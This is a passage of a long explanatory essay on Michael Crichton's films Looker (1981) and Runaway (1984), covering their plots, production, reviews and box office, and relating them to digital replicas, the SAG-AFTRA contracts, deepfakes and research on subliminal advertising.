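# Michael Crichton's films Looker (1981) and Runaway (1984): digital humans, hypnotic media and robot weapons

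## The two films, what Crichton intended, and how they were received

The American novelist and filmmaker Michael Crichton wrote and directed the science-fiction thrillers *Looker* (1981) and *Runaway* (1984). In *Looker*, a company makes digital copies of human models and uses them in television commercials that hypnotize viewers. In *Runaway*, a police squad that deals with faulty robots hunts a man who turns household machines into killers. Both films failed at the box office. Critics mostly disliked *Looker* and were divided over *Runaway*. Later writers have returned to the films largely for their technology, which resembles present-day self-guided weapons and synthetic media (images, sound or video made or altered by computer and meant to pass for recordings of real people or events).

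Crichton (1942–2008) graduated from Harvard Medical School in 1969 but did not practice, as *Treading the line between fact and fiction*, an April 1981 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, noted. By then he was a bestselling novelist, known mainly for *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), in which microscopic spores from space attack the American West. He had also directed *Westworld* (1973), in which a robot gunslinger runs amok in a theme park, and *Coma* (1978), about a business that takes hospital patients' organs for transplant.

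### The plots

The hero of *Looker* is Larry Roberts (Albert Finney), a Beverly Hills plastic surgeon. Several models bring him lists of tiny corrections, measured in fractions of a millimeter, and then start to die. His investigation leads him to Digital Matrix, a company owned by the businessman John Reston (James Coburn) and run by Jennifer Long (Leigh Taylor-Young). The company measures and scans the models to make computer copies of them. Reston plans to use the copies in commercials that put the audience into a trance, to sell both perfume and a presidential candidate. Roberts tries to protect the last of the models, Cindy Fairmont (Susan Dey), and breaks into the company's laboratory with her. The film ends with a shoot-out at Reston's headquarters during a gala demonstration of the system. Reston's henchman kills Long by mistake, Reston kills the henchman by mistake, and a police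 lieutenant who has been following Roberts kills Reston. The released film never explains why the models had to die.

*Runaway* takes place in a near future in which robots harvest crops, work in offices, cook, clean and look after children. Sergeant Jack Ramsay (Tom Selleck) belongs to the police squad that deals with "runaways", robots that have malfunctioned and become dangerous. He and his new partner, Karen Thompson (Cynthia Rhodes), go to a house where a domestic robot has killed two women, and they find that somebody has fitted it with a chip that overrides its safety features. The person responsible is Charles Luther (Gene Simmons, of the rock band Kiss), who murdered his fellow researchers at a defense contractor and set out to sell their technology on the black market. He also has bullets that follow one person's body heat, and small spider-like robots that inject acid. Luther's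 former lover Jackie Rogers (Kirstie Alley) has stolen the templates he uses to make the chips. He kills her, then kidnaps Ramsay's son to get the templates back. The two men meet at the top of an unfinished skyscraper, where Ramsay has to overcome his fear of heights. Luther ends up on the ground, where his own robot spiders kill him.

### How a comedy became a thriller

Crichton started the screenplay of *Looker* in the mid-1970s, as a joke. In October 1981 he told John Revett of *Advertising Age* that he had tried to write "a ridiculous story" about computer-animated images that entice people. But when he asked animation companies for bids, he said, nobody found the idea silly. One man told him that of course everyone was doing this work and that it was "the hot new field". The *Looker* page of Crichton's official website reprints this part of the profile. The story is rather neat, and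 Crichton was promoting the film when he told it, but his account dates from the year of release, so it is better evidence than his later recollections.

On a commentary track, apparently from 2007, Crichton said that *Looker* came about because the film of his novel *Congo* had collapsed. The story needed gorillas, which were endangered and could not be hired. According to film writer Rob Hunter's notes on the commentary, *31 Things We Learned from Michael Crichton's 'Looker' Commentary* (2020), the studio Fox had developed *Looker* to follow *Congo*. Crichton's news about the gorillas put him, as he said, "in bad odor at Fox". Fox let *Looker* go, and The Ladd Company, a production company that released through Warner Bros., made it at once. The two accounts are compatible if an old script filled a sudden gap in his schedule. The dates still don't fit neatly, because in April 1981, six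 months before *Looker* was due in theaters, The Christian Science Monitor reported that he was "just beginning work" on the film of *Congo*.

Crichton was consistent about the themes. He wanted to deal with the fixation on physical perfection and the power of advertising. He thought that as competition among advertisers grew, the artifice in their advertisements would spread into ordinary life. The website also quotes him on the chance that somebody would one day use manipulative computer-made images in a political campaign.

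According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Looker* entry, Crichton intended a comedy, the studio wanted a suspense thriller, and the result "falls confusingly between the two". Crichton's own words from 1981 confirm that he intended a comedy. The claim about the studio has weaker support, since the *Advertising Age* excerpt doesn't mention studio pressure. A reader commenting on an admiring essay by James Kenney recalled meeting Crichton in April 1982. According to this reader, Crichton had wanted a social satire and romantic comedy, while Alan Ladd Jr. had wanted a straight thriller. The recollection is unsigned and decades old, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but the cuts to the film support it.

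*I'm Here to Sell for You* (Kenney, 2021) compares the released film with the screenplay. Much of the missing material was comic. In one missing scene Roberts, still in a trance from a hypnotic commercial, goes to a supermarket and recites the advertising copy for a brand of sanitary pads to a bewildered shopper. The film also omits Pammy and Tammy, two out-of-work commercial actresses who appear repeatedly in the script and at one point try to seduce him, though a surviving still from the production suggests that Crichton filmed at least some of their scenes. The script ended with a montage of television commercials from around the world, in Swahili, Thai, German and Malay, while the released film returns to the American mock commercials already shown.

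Coburn was still annoyed in 1991, when he told an interviewer that most of his part had been cut and that a picture about how television controls people had become one about Albert Finney running around in a security guard's uniform. He was not a neutral witness, since his own part had been shortened, but his complaint fits Kenney's comparison, in which satire was cut as well as jokes.

According to Hunter, Crichton said in the commentary that the exaggerated, cartoonish tone of *Looker* was deliberate, because audiences would probably have missed the point of a serious film. Crichton drew parts of the film as caricature, which can be a fair portrayal of advertising without being a literal forecast of what he expected to happen.

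### "Not a cautionary tale"

Crichton described his aims for *Runaway* more simply. The film's page on his official website quotes him calling it "a cop movie, good guys versus bad guys". He said its subject was "the introduction of smart weapons into civilian life". Smart weapons guide themselves to a target that a person has chosen. People already expected a new coffeemaker to contain a microprocessor, and he wondered what they would expect when they bought a gun. He deliberately kept the story's date vague but, when pressed, said that its world was "about a year ahead".

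In December 1984, two weeks after *Runaway* opened, Crichton told the *Globe and Mail* of Toronto that the film "is not a cautionary tale" about technology. He called it an updated police story, with every cliché of the genre slightly altered, and said it was partly about the difference between people and machines.

Not everyone took him at his word. The *Los Angeles Times* had headed its review "Technology Cast as Villain Again", and Crichton's record made the charge hard to deny. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Runaway* identifies his main theme, "as ever", as the tendency of machinery to go wrong, and adds that the humans in his stories are usually defective too. Its entry on Crichton calls the vision behind *Coma* technophobic and paranoid. Some of the evidence comes from Crichton himself, who told The Christian Science Monitor in 1981 that the Vietnam War ought to have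 shaken American faith in technology, which "doesn't have all the answers".

The plot of *Runaway* supports Crichton, though. Its robots do break down often enough to keep a police squad busy, so the encyclopedia is right about the premise to that extent. But the killing in the house is the first robot homicide Ramsay's squad has handled, and the robot kills because Luther has put a chip in it. Flynn's *Short Review* contrasts the film's robots with those in *Westworld*, saying they have none of the earlier robots' Frankenstein quality and are "the simple tools of a high-tech society" until a madman alters them. Crichton had used the same idea in *Congo*, where gorillas kill people because other people have trained them to.

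Crichton did not live like a technophobe either. As he was finishing *Runaway*, he owned seven computers, had taught himself to program in Basic and had just written an adventure game, according to *Michael Crichton* (Staples, 1985), an interview in the magazine *Creative Computing*. He had also hired programmers to build a simulation that turned a script into a budget, and he used it on *Runaway*. When the studio wanted to know what the film would cost to shoot in Los Angeles instead of Canada, its staff took nine working days to produce the figures. Crichton said his program could have done it in about a minute. Even according to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, he seems fond of his mutinous machines, and the best parts of the film are those in which he simply watches them work.

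The term "cautionary tale" is loose enough that both sides are partly right. *Runaway* does contain a warning, and Crichton stated it himself when he asked about the microprocessor in the gun. The warning is about what a person like Luther could do with cheap, clever parts, so anyone who expects a film about machines turning on their makers will misread it.

### Money and reviews

*Looker* opened on October 30, 1981. Estimates of its cost range from $8 million to Coburn's figure of $12 million, and Crichton called it the only one of his films to go over both schedule and budget. According to *Looker (1981)*, a box-office page on The Numbers, the film took $1.1 million in its first weekend in 887 American theaters, more than a third of its theatrical total of about $3.3 million.

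*Runaway* did better than *Looker*. The Numbers' *Runaway (1984)* places it seventh in its opening weekend, December 14, with $1.2 million from 720 theaters. Attendance held up over the holidays, and the third weekend was its best, but the film grossed only about $6.8 million in total, less than the $8 million it cost to make.

James Cameron's *The Terminator*, another film about a killer robot, had come out less than two months before *Runaway*. Film Stories' *Runaway* article reports that *The Terminator* cost about $6.4 million and took in almost $80 million worldwide. The figure for *Runaway* covers only the home market, so the gap is a little smaller than it looks. The article says Cameron stole Crichton's thunder. He may have, but *Runaway* also had weak reviews and plenty of other competition that season, and nobody can say how it would have done in a quieter one. Den of Geek's *Michael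 Crichton's Runaway* argues that Cameron took a goofy idea seriously, whereas Crichton loaded a plausible one, household robots going wrong, with clichés. A month after *Runaway* was released, Crichton told the *Washington Post* that he was "bored with special effects".

The reviews of *Looker* were bad. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* enjoyed the long sequence that sends up television commercials, but he found the rest so sloppily directed that if Crichton were a plastic surgeon, he wrote, "two ears might wind up on one side of the same head" (quoted by Kenney). Pauline Kael, also quoted by Kenney, wrote that thinking about the film "could give you frostbite of the brain" and called Finney's performance possibly the laziest that a star had ever put on film. Leonard Maltin's guide conceded that the premise was intriguing but concluded that "even Finney cannot save this turkey". Time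 Out complained that it was unclear whether the film was meant to be tongue-in-cheek, as one would expect of a comedy partly converted into a thriller.

The Christian Science Monitor's *short takes (1)* called *Looker* "the most foolish entertainment ever perpetrated by a recognized moviemaker" and objected to its plot holes and its exploitative use of actresses. But it also called the film's message, that somebody may easily misuse the power of television, "critically important", and wished it had a more dignified setting. That is about as close as *Looker* came to a defense on its release. Crichton had told the *Monitor* in April that he could take almost any criticism except "That's unbelievable." *Variety* called the film "silly and unconvincing", according to the excerpt on Rotten Tomatoes' *Looker* page.

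Opinion on *Runaway* was more evenly divided, and reviewers disagreed over a problem Crichton had raised himself. He told the *Globe and Mail* that machines are so interesting to look at that they threaten to take over a film, and that he and his crew had worked hard to keep them in proportion. Janet Maslin of the *New York Times* thought he had failed, writing that he had "a much better feel for the film's gadgets than for its human players". Kevin Thomas disagreed, praising "assured, thoroughly cinematic filmmaking" in which the gadgetry did not overwhelm the human side. His review was kinder to Crichton than its headline about technology as the villain, which an editor may well have written.

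Gene Siskel of the *Chicago Tribune* gave *Runaway* two stars out of four. He found the beginning exciting but wrote that the film "quickly degenerates into a routine chase picture", according to the excerpt on Rotten Tomatoes. Neither he nor Roger Ebert recommended it on their television program, *At the Movies*. Ebert liked Selleck and Simmons but thought the film soon became clichéd. Neil Gaiman, then reviewing for the British games magazine *Imagine*, liked it more. He called the race to outwit the villain "gripping stuff, mostly" and admired the showdown on the skyscraper. His only regret was that Selleck spent so much of the time in between being a heart-throb.

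Both films still have mostly unfavorable reviews from critics. Rotten Tomatoes counts 33 percent of 21 reviews of *Looker* and 42 percent of 19 reviews of *Runaway* as favorable. These samples are small and mix reviews from the 1980s with others from the 2020s, so they do not show what audiences thought at the time.

### How to judge a film's foresight

Admirers of the two films tend to concede most of this but point to the technology. Film Stories, for example, finds *Runaway* dated as a thriller but credits Crichton with a talent as a futurist, because the film shows a camera drone, a video doorbell and household robots that look much like the real ones of forty years later. Such matches are easy to find, and it is hard to know how much credit Crichton deserves for them.

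Crichton was sometimes skeptical of this kind of credit. When *Twister*, a film about tornado chasers that he co-wrote, came out one May, a run of real tornadoes followed and people marveled that he had predicted them. He pointed out that there are always hundreds of tornadoes in May. He was also modest about his method, which was to read current research and imagine the next step. "If I can imagine it, someone else is already doing it," he said. While writing *Congo*, he worried constantly that real work would overtake the book, and about eight months before it was published, *Scientific American* ran a cover story on superconducting computers, one of the ideas in the novel.

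Crichton made a larger claim on the *Looker* commentary. In Hunter's transcription, he said that he sometimes felt he was living in the future, and treated things as having happened "when they haven't happened yet". He also said he could not recall doing any research for the film. That is hard to reconcile with his 1981 account of visiting the animation companies, and here too the earlier account is probably more reliable.

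Crichton's remarks suggest three questions about each device in the two films. The first is whether people were already building it when he wrote the script. If they were, he deserves credit for noticing, which is a real skill but different from foresight. The animation companies had already partly answered this question for him about the computer-made images in *Looker*.

The second question is whether the predicted technology arrived, and in what form. The tornado example shows why vague forecasts deserve little credit. A forecast that computers will become more important, or that some robots will break down, comes true in almost any future. Predicting a bullet that follows one chosen person around a corner is much riskier.

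The third question is whether the film got the workings and the harm right. A device may arrive when the film predicted but work on a different principle from the film's, or harm different people. The *Monitor*'s reviewer was already separating the two in 1981, dismissing the plot of *Looker* as foolish but taking its concern about television seriously.

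## Copying a person: the digital actors of Looker

Digital Matrix, the company in *Looker*, makes what American lawmakers now call a digital replica, which is a computer-made likeness of a real, identifiable person that can perform without that person. Retouching, by contrast, changes a picture that somebody actually posed for. A synthetic performer is also computer-made but does not copy any one real person, so there is nobody who can consent, refuse or ask for money, as the person copied in a digital replica (or that person's heirs) can.

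### From the operating table to the screen

Digital Matrix starts by changing the women themselves. One patient tells Roberts, the surgeon, that her nose is 0.2 millimeters too narrow and her cheekbones 0.4 millimeters too high. As Kenney recounts, Roberts tries to talk the women out of surgery but gives in when a colleague argues that someone less competent will operate if he doesn't.

Jennifer Long, who runs the company, tells Roberts that after the operations its computer rated the women as visually perfect in still pictures, but their scores became inconsistent once they moved. Crichton shows the problem during the filming of a volleyball commercial, in which Cindy Fairmont has to leap exactly as a computer has specified and keeps missing her marks. The technicians finally tell her that they will finish the commercial with computer-generated images, for which she must come to the laboratory.

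A machine maps Cindy's naked body as she turns in front of it, and the company keeps the result as a computer model. Crichton remembered that the scene took days to shoot and that Susan Dey, who played Cindy, was not enthusiastic about doing it undressed.

The last step takes place at John Reston's headquarters, where a whole floor holds real sets, including kitchens and car showrooms. Robot cameras film the empty sets while computers insert the copies into the footage in real time. During the final shoot-out, Reston's guests downstairs see armed men wandering among digital actors selling breakfast cereal.

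Glenn Erickson, in his 2018 review *Looker*, objects that Crichton has the process backwards. Filmmakers put real actors against fake backgrounds because sets cost money to build, whereas Reston builds the sets and fakes the actors. Erickson compares Reston's method to Magicam, an experimental process by the effects designer Douglas Trumbull that linked two cameras to put live actors into miniature sets and was also cumbersome and expensive.

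Erickson also notices a more serious gap in the film, where nobody explains how the copies get their movements and expressions. A scan records the shape of a body at rest, but not how it jumps or smiles. Real productions later filled this gap with motion capture, which records a live performer's movements and transfers them to a computer figure. Digital Matrix turned to copying because Cindy could not move as the computer required, so Crichton left out the step the company needed most.

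### The first computer-generated human?

Information International Inc., usually known as Triple-I, made the computer images of Cindy's body. It was also one of the four companies that worked on the effects of *Tron* (1982), according to Rhizome's *Pre-Tron Triple-I CGI in Michael Crichton's "Looker"* (2011). The model was a mesh of flat polygons that approximated the surface of a body. The computer then shaded the mesh, calculating how light or dark each part should appear, so that the figure looked solid. Histories of visual effects often credit *Looker* with the first computer-generated human character and the first shaded three-dimensional computer graphics in a feature film.

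Both claims that *Looker* was first need to be more specific, because *Futureworld* (1976), a *Westworld* sequel that Crichton had no part in, had already shown a computer-animated hand and face. The hand came from a 1972 short film for which Edwin Catmull, later a founder of Pixar, had digitized his own left hand. The face came from a 1974 short by Fred Parke.

*Looker* put a shaded computer model of a whole human body into a feature film and presented it as a copy of a particular woman. The model does not act, but appears on monitors inside the story as a display of the data that the company has collected. Live actors, filmed in the ordinary way, play the finished copies that sell products in the film's commercials. *Rendez-vous in Montreal*, a 1987 short film by Nadia Magnenat Thalmann and Daniel Thalmann, came closer to what Reston is selling in *Looker*. Six people worked for a year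 to make computer copies of Marilyn Monroe and Humphrey Bogart that could talk, show emotion and shake hands in a café.

Accounts of the real scanning technology behind the story differ. Crichton later recalled that there was only one digital scanner, which he thought was in Dallas and possibly belonged to NASA. He believed it worked by touching a person with physical points, like the toy in which a hand pushes up a bed of pins. In February 1981, the *New York Times* reported that he had asked a Los Angeles computer company how one might copy people for commercials without the idea looking ridiculous, and had discovered that a Texas company was already doing it by tomography, which builds up a solid shape from a series of cross-sections. These are different methods, so either one description is wrong or they concern different machines. The newspaper's version was published much closer to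 the event, but a film column is not the most reliable source for an exact technical term.

Both accounts put a working machine in Texas before the film came out, so Crichton did not invent the body scan. He noticed it early and asked what an advertiser would do with it.

### Why the models die

Kenney saw *Looker* at eleven, when it came out, and remembers his father asking afterward why they had to kill the models. The released film doesn't explain why, although Crichton wrote and shot an explanation.

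In the missing scene, which lasts nine or ten minutes, Reston's henchman catches Roberts and Cindy after their break-in at the laboratory and takes them to Reston's mansion, where Reston is giving a dinner for his presidential candidate. Reston explains that the three dead women, and Cindy too, were living examples of the company's research. "They were the measurements," he says. "We had to destroy the database." He adds that it is corporate policy to shred old documents so that competitors cannot get them. Roberts and Cindy then escape across the roof of the greenhouse where the guests are dining. According to a reader's letter that Erickson prints, NBC restored the scene when it showed the film in 1985. The 2018 Blu-ray includes it as an extra.

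This is about the best satirical joke in the script, because Reston applies an ordinary rule about paperwork to human beings with a straight face, but it is a poor motive for murder. The women earned their living by being photographed, so a competitor could have measured them from a magazine, and Reston himself was about to broadcast copies with the same measurements nationwide. Kenney adds that the women might already have told people about Digital Matrix, and that a string of dead models was bound to interest the police. He calls the scheme ridiculous but thinks cutting the scene was a mistake, because it left the audience with no explanation. Erickson, who has also seen the scene, finds the premise trite even with the explanation, and suspects that the women die because Crichton needed a murder mystery.

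Berens's 2023 column *Retro Futures* gives a different motive, which is that the company kills the models to avoid paying them the $200,000 a year in perpetuity they were promised for being scanned. This is simpler than the explanation in Reston's speech, and it makes the murders a dispute about labor. But four models would have cost $800,000 a year, which is not much to a billionaire who expects to choose the next president.

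Erickson asks why the company would have a surgeon trim fractions of a millimeter off real noses when it could change the digital copy far more easily. Some dialogue that Crichton cut strengthens this objection by showing that the company already alters its digital models. In it, Kenney reports, Long explains that the company adjusts them to suit the audience, with exaggerated sexual characteristics for men and a different image for women. As she talks, the bust of Cindy's computer model grows and shrinks.

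The order of events offers a partial defense. Long tells Roberts that her company's experiment with the women's measurements has recently ended. On this reading, Digital Matrix first tried to make perfect live performers, and turned to copying when the surgically altered women still did not move perfectly. The surgery was then an abandoned method rather than a stage in making the copies. This reading is coherent, but it makes the murders seem even stranger, because the company had little reason to kill to protect measurements from a failed experiment.

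### The strike of 2023

In July 2023 the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike against the film and television studios. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors (extras), pay them for one day, and use their likenesses "for the rest of eternity". SlashFilm's *Jurassic Park's Creator Predicted The Strangest Part Of The SAG Strike*, published as the strike began, called this "the exact dastardly plot" of *Looker*.

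The studios denied it. According to Michigan Public's *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI*, an NPR report from the same summer, they said a producer could use an extra's replica only on the project that had hired the extra. Both sides were bargaining in public, so neither description is neutral. They also disagreed about consent. The studios wanted to ask extras for permission once, after hiring them, while the union wanted to negotiate each use separately.

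Nobody disputed that the scans took place. Alexandria Rubalcaba, an extra on the Disney+ series *WandaVision*, told NPR that the crew had sent her and dozens of others to a trailer, where cameras recorded each of them for about 15 minutes with their arms out and in, looking scared and surprised. Nobody told her whether or how the studio would use the scans. Another extra, Dom Lubsey, described a large cylinder fitted with hundreds of small cameras. All five background actors NPR interviewed said that they had not expected to be scanned, and that they had felt they had little choice because they might lose work if they refused.

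The resemblance to Cindy's visit to the laboratory is close, and Crichton deserves a good deal of credit for it, but "exact" is too strong. Reston wants a few exceptional faces to sell things, whereas the studios wanted to fill crowds cheaply. Apple, for instance, had multiplied the digital doubles of 20 extras into a stadium crowd that appeared to number 26,000, according to Michigan Public. The pay also differs. Rubalcaba earned $187 a day, while Digital Matrix offered its models $200,000 a year, if Berens is right. On paper, those terms were far better than what the union said the studios were offering extras.

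### Replicas and synthetic performers in late 2026

The strike ended with a contract that requires a performer's informed consent, and payment, for creating and using a digital replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's summary. Two years later the union reached an agreement for commercials, the business in which *Looker* is set. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that the agreement generally requires 48 hours' notice before a performer works on the creation or use of a replica, whereas in the film Cindy learns on the set that she is going to have one.

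In June 2026 union members ratified a new four-year film and television contract. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reported that more than 90 percent of voters approved it, on a turnout of about 19 percent. The main worry this time was synthetic performers. The producers state in the agreement that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

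To pass the test, a synthetic performer must add value compared with a live actor or that actor's digital replica, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. A replica can do nearly everything that a synthetic performer can, so a producer will seldom be able to show that the synthetic one is necessary. The union treated digital replicas as a threat in 2023, but it now prefers them to synthetic performers because a producer who uses a replica must ask and pay the actor.

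If the two sides disagree about a use, the union can go to an arbitrator. The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval* quotes a summary under which the damages may exceed what a human performer would have earned. If damages were limited to the ordinary fee, a producer would have little to lose by breaking the terms. The union expects these terms to confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. It may be right, but a statement of what producers "intend" is weaker than a ban, and much will depend on how arbitrators interpret "significant".

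A union contract protects only people who work under it, but the NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give every individual a federal right to control the use of their voice and likeness in digital replicas. People and companies that make or distribute an unauthorized replica would be liable (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Online platforms would also have to take down unlicensed replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30 (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

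Tilly Norwood, a photorealistic "AI actress" that the British studio Particle6 introduced in 2025, is a synthetic performer, with no single model for the studio to scan or pay. For that reason, the character is not the present-day Cindy that writers sometimes take it to be. *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* (Cerrullo, 2026) reports that the studio's founder, Eline van der Velden, and her team went through some 2,000 versions of the character. In July 2026 the studio announced a feature film, *Misaligned*, with the character in the lead. Particle6's website, *Tilly Norwood*, presents the character as an "awareness project" and calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure.

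SAG-AFTRA answered in 2025 that Tilly Norwood is not an actor. It also complained that developers train such systems on human performers' work without paying the performers. The injured party in this dispute is a large group of actors, most of whom could never identify their own contribution to the result. Awards bodies have also begun to take sides. Hannan (2026) reports in *AI & the Film Industry* that only acting demonstrably performed by humans now qualifies for an Oscar.

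Crichton wrote two characters in roughly this position, the commercial actresses Pammy and Tammy, but dropped them from *Looker*. They are out of work because computers keep choosing other women. No one copies them or tries to kill them, and their loss of work is closer to what many actors now fear than anything that happens to Cindy.

### Copies without a scanner

Smith (2026), in *Michael Crichton's Overlooked Sci-Fi Thriller Had Groundbreaking Visual Effects*, is generous in crediting Crichton with foreseeing artificial intelligence. Digital Matrix measures people, and it can copy Cindy only because she comes to the laboratory and stands still. Given enough footage of a face, a present-day program can learn how it looks from different angles and with different expressions, then fit it onto someone else's performance. In 2021 the effects artist Chris Ume and the impersonator Miles Fisher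 made videos of a convincing fake Tom Cruise playing golf and doing magic tricks, without needing to scan Cruise. Fisher supplied the movement, a step that Crichton had skipped.

Once recordings are enough to copy a person, anyone who has appeared on camera can be copied, and the copier doesn't need to own a laboratory. Berens thinks the film's main error was to imagine one very rich corporation with machines that nobody else had. Companies now distribute such tools to enormous numbers of users. Most are harmless, but some are anonymous people with ordinary computers who put celebrities' faces into pornography, and their victims have a harder time finding them than Reston's victims would have finding him. Crichton came nearer to this problem in his 1992 novel *Rising Sun*, in which the villains frame a man by putting his face on a murderer in security footage, though there too the forgers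 are skilled professionals.

He also assumed that a company with a perfect copy of a performer would want to get rid of the original, as Reston does with his models. In practice, performers have kept a claim on their copies, and the disputes have been over permission and fees. The 2023 contract also covers replicas of deceased performers, so a studio still needs consent to use a dead actor's copy and still has to pay for it.

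## Measured attention and hypnotic television in Looker

The digital models in *Looker* exist to sell things. To make them sell better, Digital Matrix measures where a viewer looks, tailors the commercial to that viewer, and puts the viewer into a trance. The film treats these methods as a single technology, but a working trance would make persuasion unnecessary, while an advertiser who only measures attention or tailors commercials still has to persuade people.

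### Where Roberts looks

While the machine scans Cindy, Jennifer Long shows Roberts a commercial. He has sensors on his fingers and a rod with a small mirror in front of his eyes. Long then tells him that the equipment has been recording his "visual fixation", which was on the model's breasts, not the product. She presses a few keys, and the product moves in front of the breasts. In dialogue that Kenney quotes, she explains that the computer is redesigning the commercial around his "specific responses".

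Erickson remembers the trick a little differently, with the product appearing after a cut at the spot where the model's chest had just been. He objects that this hardly needs a computer, since film directors have long steered the audience's eyes in the same way. Directors do use such cuts, but they have to guess where people are looking, which Long has measured. Psychologists had already spent decades recording how readers' eyes moved over printed advertisements. Crichton added a machine that measures a viewer and immediately revises the commercial.

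In 1981 an advertiser could have done little with the result, because a television station sent the same picture to every set. A commercial rebuilt around Roberts's gaze would have gone to everybody else as well. Long's cut lines about adjusting the digital models avoid this problem, because they concern "major audiences", sorted by age and sex, rather than single viewers. Advertisers could have reached such groups through broadcast television, because they already chose programs according to who watched them.

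The internet later made the individual version practical, because a website or an app can show each person a different advertisement. Advertising platforms now record what people click on, watch and buy, and choose automatically among several versions of an advertisement. Crichton's short scene combined measuring attention with tailoring the message, both of which are now ordinary business practices. He was less accurate about the equipment. Market researchers do use eye trackers, but most everyday measurement relies on cruder signs, such as whether somebody stopped scrolling, and doesn't require an observer behind a mirror.

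### The LOOKER device

LOOKER stands for "Light Ocular-Oriented Kinetic Emotive Responses". In the commercials, the performers' eyes glow as they tell viewers what to buy. According to the pop-culture website RetroZap, the company inserts light pulses at the moment of the sales pitch. Erickson points out that viewers at home have normal televisions, so the trance must somehow travel in the broadcast signal.

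The same pulses power a gun. Anyone it hits loses consciousness for a while without noticing that time has passed, so the attacker can push a model off a balcony and make her death look like suicide. Roberts sees a sink overflow in an instant and finds that his lip is bleeding. During a car chase he is hit and comes to in an ornamental fountain, after his car has rolled through a park. Crichton recalled on his commentary track that he had wanted the changes during these blackouts to be subtle, but found that people noticed only large ones. Bill Chambers of the website Film Freak Central notes that Crichton shot the laboratory fight mostly from the attacker's point of view, so the audience watches the stunned Roberts take the blows. Roberts finally saves himself with mirrored sunglasses, which reflect the light.

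The gun and the commercials have to produce opposite effects, since a victim of the gun does nothing and remembers nothing, while a hypnotized shopper has to remember the brand and go out to buy it. Crichton cut the supermarket scene that connected the two, in which Roberts acted on one of the commercials that had been playing when the gun stunned him. Without that scene, the film is vague about how a trance leads to a sale. Chambers asks what practical use the device is supposed to have. Berens calls it a MacGuffin, an object that keeps the plot moving but needn't be taken seriously.

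The trance also fits badly with the rest of the company's research. If the signal comes from the performer's eyes, Long's improved commercial directs the viewer's gaze away from it and toward the product. A company that could hypnotize the public would also have little reason to care about a 0.2-millimeter difference in a performer's nose.

The reviewer for the website Moria doubts that any firm could get away with broadcasting such commercials. A real case from 2000 supports this doubt. A Republican group ran a television advertisement that briefly highlighted the letters "rats" in the word "Democrats", and it came off the air after people noticed and there was an outcry. Television is a poor place to hide a signal because anyone can record a broadcast and go through it frame by frame.

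### Senator Harrison and "persuasion without coercion"

Reston's candidate for president is Senator Robert Harrison. At the gala demonstration, guests see a digital replica of Harrison that gives whatever speech Reston has programmed. According to RetroZap, the replica also carries the LOOKER pulses. It attacks "faceless corporations with their expensive media campaigns", though such a corporation created it. Harrison also promises "I will save you from the media." Running against the media was already a familiar tactic, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had famously attacked television news in 1969, though Kenney sees a forecast of Donald Trump in Harrison's speech. The newer idea was a candidate whose words and face a company could generate as required.

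Reston also gives a speech about television without hypnosis. He says the government has to force children to go to school, but nobody forces them to watch television, which he calls "persuasion without coercion". Free people choose to spend a fifth of their lives in front of a box with pictures, he says, and they consider those fifteen years entertainment, though the same time in prison would be a punishment. He adds that more than a year and a half of that viewing is commercials. His figures are consistent with one another. Fifteen years is a fifth of a 75-year life, and a year and a half of commercials is about six minutes per hour of viewing, which is if anything low for American commercial television.

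This is a better argument than the one in the plot. It needs no invented device, and viewers can check it against how they spend their own evenings. Crichton also illustrates it when Cindy, in fear for her life, visits her parents, who speak to her affectionately but cannot take their eyes off a sitcom. Moria considers this the one potent image in the film's case against television, and nobody in the scene is in a trance. The released film closes with a voice-over about how much of our lives we spend watching commercials, so Crichton evidently wanted audiences to leave with that thought.

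The speech doesn't show that time in front of a screen leads to influence, since someone can watch 18 months of commercials in a lifetime and ignore most of them. Erickson finds the film's remarks about television lazy because television is such an easy target. Reston doesn't seem to trust his own argument either, since he relies on the pulses.

### Crichton's forecast and the record of subliminal advertising

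In the 1981 *Advertising Age* profile on the *Looker* page of Crichton's website, Revett reported that Crichton felt "some sort of subliminal or high-tech generated advertising" was bound to appear on television. Crichton called it "below the belt" advertising, but he did not expect literal mind control. Revett wrote that it would probably be less blatant than the commercials in the film and more of "a subtle intrusion". Elsewhere on the page, Crichton extends the idea to politics.

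The forecast is loose because "subliminal or high-tech" covers two different things. Subliminal advertising, strictly speaking, uses messages too brief or faint for people to notice consciously. Its reputation goes back to 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages at moviegoers. Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, to which Berens compares *Looker*, appeared the same year. In 1962, Vicary admitted that he had made up his results in an interview with *Advertising Age*, which later published Crichton's forecast.

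A public test had already gone badly for him. In January 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed the words "telephone now" 352 times during a half-hour program. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* reports no noticeable increase in calls. Thousands of viewers wrote in to describe sudden urges to fetch a beer, go to the bathroom or change the channel, but none guessed the message.

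Later laboratory work has found that subliminal messages have small effects under narrow conditions. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, cite a meta-analysis, a pooling of many studies, that found an average correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal messages and people's choices, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in those choices. In one well-known experiment, flashing the name "Lipton Ice" made people more inclined to drink it, but only if they were thirsty. In their own experiment, Bustin and colleagues showed 140 American adults either "Red Bull" or the same letters scrambled, in flashes of about a thirtieth of a second. Those who saw the brand name rated their likelihood of ordering the drink at 3.4 on a seven-point scale, against 2.6 for the others. The difference came from people who scored high on a test of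 thrill-seeking.

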